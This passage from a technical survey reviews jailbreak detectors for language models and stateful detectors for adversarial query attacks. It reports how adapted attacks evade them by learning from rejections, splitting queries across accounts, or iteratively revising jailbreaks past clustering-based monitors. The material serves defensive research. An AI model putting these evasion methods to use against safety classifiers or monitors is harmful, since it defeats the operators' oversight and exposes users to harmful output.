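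With both changes, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.97 across six models and two groups of jailbreaks. The detector needs almost no extra computation because the model calculates the first token's probabilities anyway. However, the six models date from 2023, and manipulation is not the only cause of low confidence. A story can begin in many ways, so a harmless request for one could also lead to an uncertain first token.

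Other detectors examine the model's internal activity. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, recorded the internal features of every token in a set of ordinary prompts and jailbreaks. For each layer, this gives a three-dimensional array X of prompts, token positions and features, which they approximated as a sum of R simple patterns:

X ≈ Σ_r a_r ∘ b_r ∘ c_r

Here ∘ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. The list a_r contains how strongly each prompt shows pattern r, and b_r and c_r describe the token positions and features involved. A small classifier then learns to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts using the values in a_r.

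Kadali and Papalexakis used these classifiers to decide which layers the model should skip for each new prompt. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, so that the model's own refusals would not affect the result. Skipping the chosen layers blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behavior on 94% of ordinary prompts. If 1% of prompts were jailbreaks, only about 12% of the prompts it disrupted would be jailbreaks.

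The classifiers need labeled jailbreaks, which makes them a version of the second-classifier approach used for images. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that training on more kinds of attack would improve coverage. The first-token detector doesn't need such data in its basic form, which is an advantage against new attacks, but it relies on all of them lowering the model's confidence in its first token.

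Some detectors look for manipulation and harm separately. One is JBShield, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*. It flags a prompt only if it finds both internal activity associated with toxic content and activity associated with jailbreaks. This should avoid false alarms on oddly worded but harmless prompts, and it leaves the model to refuse harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak.

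### Classifiers for harmful requests

AI companies also run classifiers that check directly whether content is harmful, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags text that is toxic or breaks the company's policies. These classifiers can catch a harmful request in ordinary language, but Nguyen and colleagues note that general-purpose ones may miss jailbreaks that disguise what the user wants. A company can also check the model's answer, which may be easier to judge because a disguised request can still produce an openly harmful answer.

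Services differ in which requests they forbid. Nguyen and colleagues built a detector for a platform where medical students practice by talking to simulated patients. They counted a message as a jailbreak attempt if the student tried to steer the model toward unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behavior, so a joke unrelated to medicine could count. Four small language models scored each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethics and distraction, and a final classifier combined the scores.

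On 281 messages from conversations held out of training, the best version caught 82% of the attempts with a precision of 75%. These figures imply that it flagged 17 of 220 acceptable messages, a false positive rate of 7.7%. Its precision had been 91% in cross-validation on the training conversations, but the reported figures imply that attempts made up about half of those messages and only 22% of the held-out ones. That difference is enough to explain the lower precision, so the drop is not evidence that the detector raised false alarms more readily on new conversations. If attempts made up 1% of messages, precision would be about 10%.

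The held-out conversations came from the same platform and testing period, so they show how the detector handles new conversations but not new kinds of attack. The jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested could miss most of a family of attacks or flag many real users' harmless prompts, depending on the threshold. A prompt detector therefore needs separate tests on kinds of attack left out of its training and on ordinary prompts from the service that will use it.

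## Detecting attacks from a series of queries

Suppose an applicant earns 4,000 a month, owes 1,600 and doesn't know the bank's limit, but can submit as many online applications as they like. They want to find the smallest false income that gets the loan approved. The bank refuses 4,000 and approves 5,000, so the applicant keeps trying the middle of the remaining range. The bank approves 4,500, refuses 4,250, 4,375 and 4,438, and approves 4,469. After these seven applications, the applicant knows that the lowest income the bank will approve is between 4,438 and 4,469.

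Each of these records is consistent and ordinary, so a detector that checks them one at a time has no basis for flagging any. Across the series, however, the debt stays the same while the incomes close in on the point where the answer changes. In stateful detection, the defender keeps earlier queries and looks for such patterns.

An image has thousands of values that an attacker could change, so finding an adversarial image usually takes many queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, explain that these queries resemble one another because the attack moves in small steps and tries many nearby images before each one. It needs those extra queries to find a good direction because the model returns only a label. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that consecutive queries in such attacks were 20 to 380 times closer together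 than randomly paired photographs.

### No counterpart for unfamiliar data

A farm that applies to a bank for salaried households doesn't adjust its figures based on the bank's last answer. If many farms apply, a test on batches of records might show that the bank's customers have changed, but the figures would not get steadily closer to the bank's limit. OOD detection therefore has no equivalent of this signal. An attacker who repeatedly adjusts an unfamiliar input to get it past an OOD detector, however, would produce the same pattern.

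The trace shows that somebody is searching, but it doesn't show their reason. For example, a customer who tries several incomes in the bank's loan calculator may just want to know how a pay rise would affect the result.

### Storing and comparing queries

The detector that Chen and colleagues designed works in four steps:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into 256 numbers. Its training gives slightly shifted, rotated or brightened copies of an image similar numbers.
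2. The detector stores these numbers separately for each account.
3. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar stored queries and averages their distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query and clears the account's history, and the service can close the account.

The score in the third step is

d(x) = (1/50) Σ_i ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖

where E is the encoder and x_1 to x_50 are the nearest stored queries. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if they arrived in random order.

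Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered many detections. One needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other needed 14,720 and triggered 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, almost as soon as the detector had enough query history to make a comparison. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, even the second attack requires nearly 300 accounts.

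Chen and colleagues also tried to disguise the queries. Their best disguise succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. It triggered only 12 with a simpler detector that compared pixels directly instead of using the encoder.

Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It first rounds the pixel values to a few levels, which removes tiny changes. It then slides a window of 20 values along the image and computes a hash at each position. A hash is a number that identifies the window's contents but is impractical to convert back into them. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so near-identical images have near-identical fingerprints. Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored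 fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually after two to seven queries, although one slow-moving attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false positive rate was below 0.1%.

### Learning from rejections

An attacker can learn from a rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, retested four stateful detectors with attacks that use this information to adapt. Unmodified attacks never succeeded against Blacklight in their tests, but for every combination of detector and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

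Evading the detector was also cheap. One attack on CIFAR-10 typically needs about 900 queries without a defense, and it needed about 1,500 against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 on commercial services.

Chen and colleagues' detector did worse in this retest than in their own evaluation. Attackers needed only 2 to 21 accounts, partly because the attacks finished within about 1,100 queries.

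With a stricter threshold, Blacklight treated less similar queries as matches, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The change also raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images.

### Honest users who send similar inputs

Suppose the bank's loan calculator flags a query if at least three earlier queries list the same debt and an income within r of the new one. The table compares the search described above with the queries of two honest customers who each try four incomes.

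| Distance r | Attacker's search | Customer who tries 4,400, 4,450, 4,500 and 4,550 | Customer who tries 4,000, 4,100, 4,200 and 4,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| **150** | Flagged at the seventh query | Flagged at the fourth | Not flagged |
| **300** | Flagged at the sixth query | Flagged at the fourth | Flagged at the fourth |

No distance in the table catches the attacker without also flagging an honest customer, and the honest customers get flagged sooner.

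The bank must also decide how long to keep queries. If it deletes them after a day, an attacker can submit one a day and never be flagged. But if it compares queries from all customers, keeping them longer produces more coincidental matches. Suppose the calculator receives 1,000 queries a day, and an unrelated query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a new one. If the bank keeps queries for one day, a new query has an average of 0.1 coincidental matches, and the chance of three or more is about 0.02%. If it keeps them for 30 days, the average is three and the chance is 58%.

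Keeping a separate history for each account would remove these coincidences. But the attacker could then split the seven queries among three accounts, with at most three in each, and never be flagged. Coincidences are less common with images because two unrelated photographs rarely agree on thousands of values. Good results on images may therefore not carry over to short records.

Video frames resemble one another even when nobody is searching for an adversarial input. To avoid mistaking them for an attack, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) add a second stage in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. When the detector finds a series of at least 15 similar queries, it takes the probability that the classifier gave the first image's class in each query, and uses a standard statistical test to check whether these probabilities depend on earlier ones. They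 should in an attack, because each query builds on previous answers.

The table shows how many series each detector flagged out of 100 of each kind. Each series had 50 queries, and the ranges cover results on two datasets. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen to maximize its overall accuracy.

| Series | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-stage detector |
|---|---|---|---|
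| **Attacks** | 100 | 41–53 | 100 |
| **Unrelated photographs** | 0–18 | 0 | 0 |
| **One photograph with random noise** | 76–97 | 0 | 0 |
| **Successive camera images** | 96–100 | 0 | 0 |

On camera images, Blacklight could avoid false alarms only by missing about half of the attacks, while the two-stage detector made no errors. In a mixed stream of queries, however, the two-stage detector's reported false positive rate on ImageNet averaged 6%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to photographs with similar backgrounds.

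The second stage assumes that an honest series of queries has no trend. A camera filming a sunset might produce one, and so would a loan customer who slightly raises the income they enter with each query. Their approval probability would rise steadily, much as it could in an attack.

Lee and colleagues also report that two of the adapted attacks from the 2023 retest never succeeded against the first stage of their detector within 50,000 queries. But in the same experiment, those attacks also never succeeded against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for them there. The experiment may therefore have used a weaker version of the attacks, so it is only limited evidence that the new detector can resist them.

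### Groups of prompts

Stateful detection is harder to apply to language models because attackers can reword a prompt freely and many honest users ask similar questions. A group of similar prompts is therefore not suspicious in itself, and a person or an automated system has to judge the content.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to catch attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send them from different accounts. The monitor groups requests from all accounts by meaning, and a second language model reads a group only when enough suspicion has built up. In simulated traffic, it caught such attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that reads one conversation at a time, with almost no added delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

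Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested this design against attacks that keep revising a jailbreak until a safety classifier lets it through. The defence cut one attack's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9% when the attacks weren't adapted to it. Attacks adapted to the grouping succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, and attackers didn't need to know the defender's exact settings.

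The defense also blocked 3.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.35% for the classifier alone. Attackers could make this worse by getting groups of ordinary prompts blocked. With 250 queries (0.1% of all traffic), they raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points.

Sabolić and colleagues measured the attacks' success rates with no ordinary traffic in the system. Brown and colleagues found detection harder in heavier traffic, so the results for unadapted attacks may be somewhat optimistic. Both teams studied detectors that group prompts by similarity, and a detector that links prompts in another way might have different weaknesses.

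### Attacks that need few queries

The number of queries varies widely between attacks. The slower attack in the original test by Chen and colleagues averaged 325,200 queries. In the 2023 retest, successful adapted attacks on image classifiers averaged between 145 and about 38,000, depending on the attack, detector and dataset. Some attempts succeeded after two or three queries, which gave the detector little to compare.

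A detector therefore has to catch attacks early as well as reliably. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that Blacklight caught almost none of three attacks within their first three to five queries. This fits Blacklight's original results, in which one of these attacks took six or seven queries to detect. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a detector with an average false positive rate of 0.04% and a precision of 98% when 1% of queries were attacks. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, but some attacks succeeded within ten.

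In transferred attacks, like those that Itzhakev and colleagues ran on tabular data, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and may need to query the target only once. A stateful detector then has no series of queries to compare.

Defending against transferred attacks requires a different method. Chen and colleagues combined their detector with a classifier trained on attacks against several other models. This cut the success rate of a transferred FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 from 74% to 14%, about the same as the new classifier's error rate on clean images. That error rate was 14.6%, up from 7.8% before the change.

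An attacker who will accept any misclassified image may not need to alter one. A classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one in 13 ordinary images, so the attacker can submit unrelated photographs until one is misclassified, without producing a series of similar queries.

### Storage and privacy

Storing image queries takes little space. Chen and colleagues estimated that 10.8 million encoded queries would take 5.5 gigabytes, and Li and colleagues estimated 2 gigabytes for a million Blacklight fingerprints. Lee and colleagues' detector used at most about 25 megabytes because it discards older series, but discarding them might help an attacker who waits between queries.

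Waiting for the original Blacklight to clear its records was not a practical way to evade it. If it cleared them once a day, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed the next day would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks. The adapted attacks in the 2023 retest did not need to wait for the records to be cleared.

Keeping queries for longer than the service otherwise needs them also creates a privacy risk. Storing encoded images or hashes instead of the originals reduces this risk. The risk is harder to reduce with language models, because the second model has to read the earlier prompts to judge a group. The defender must therefore keep some prompts in readable form and compare them across accounts, including prompts from people who have done nothing wrong.
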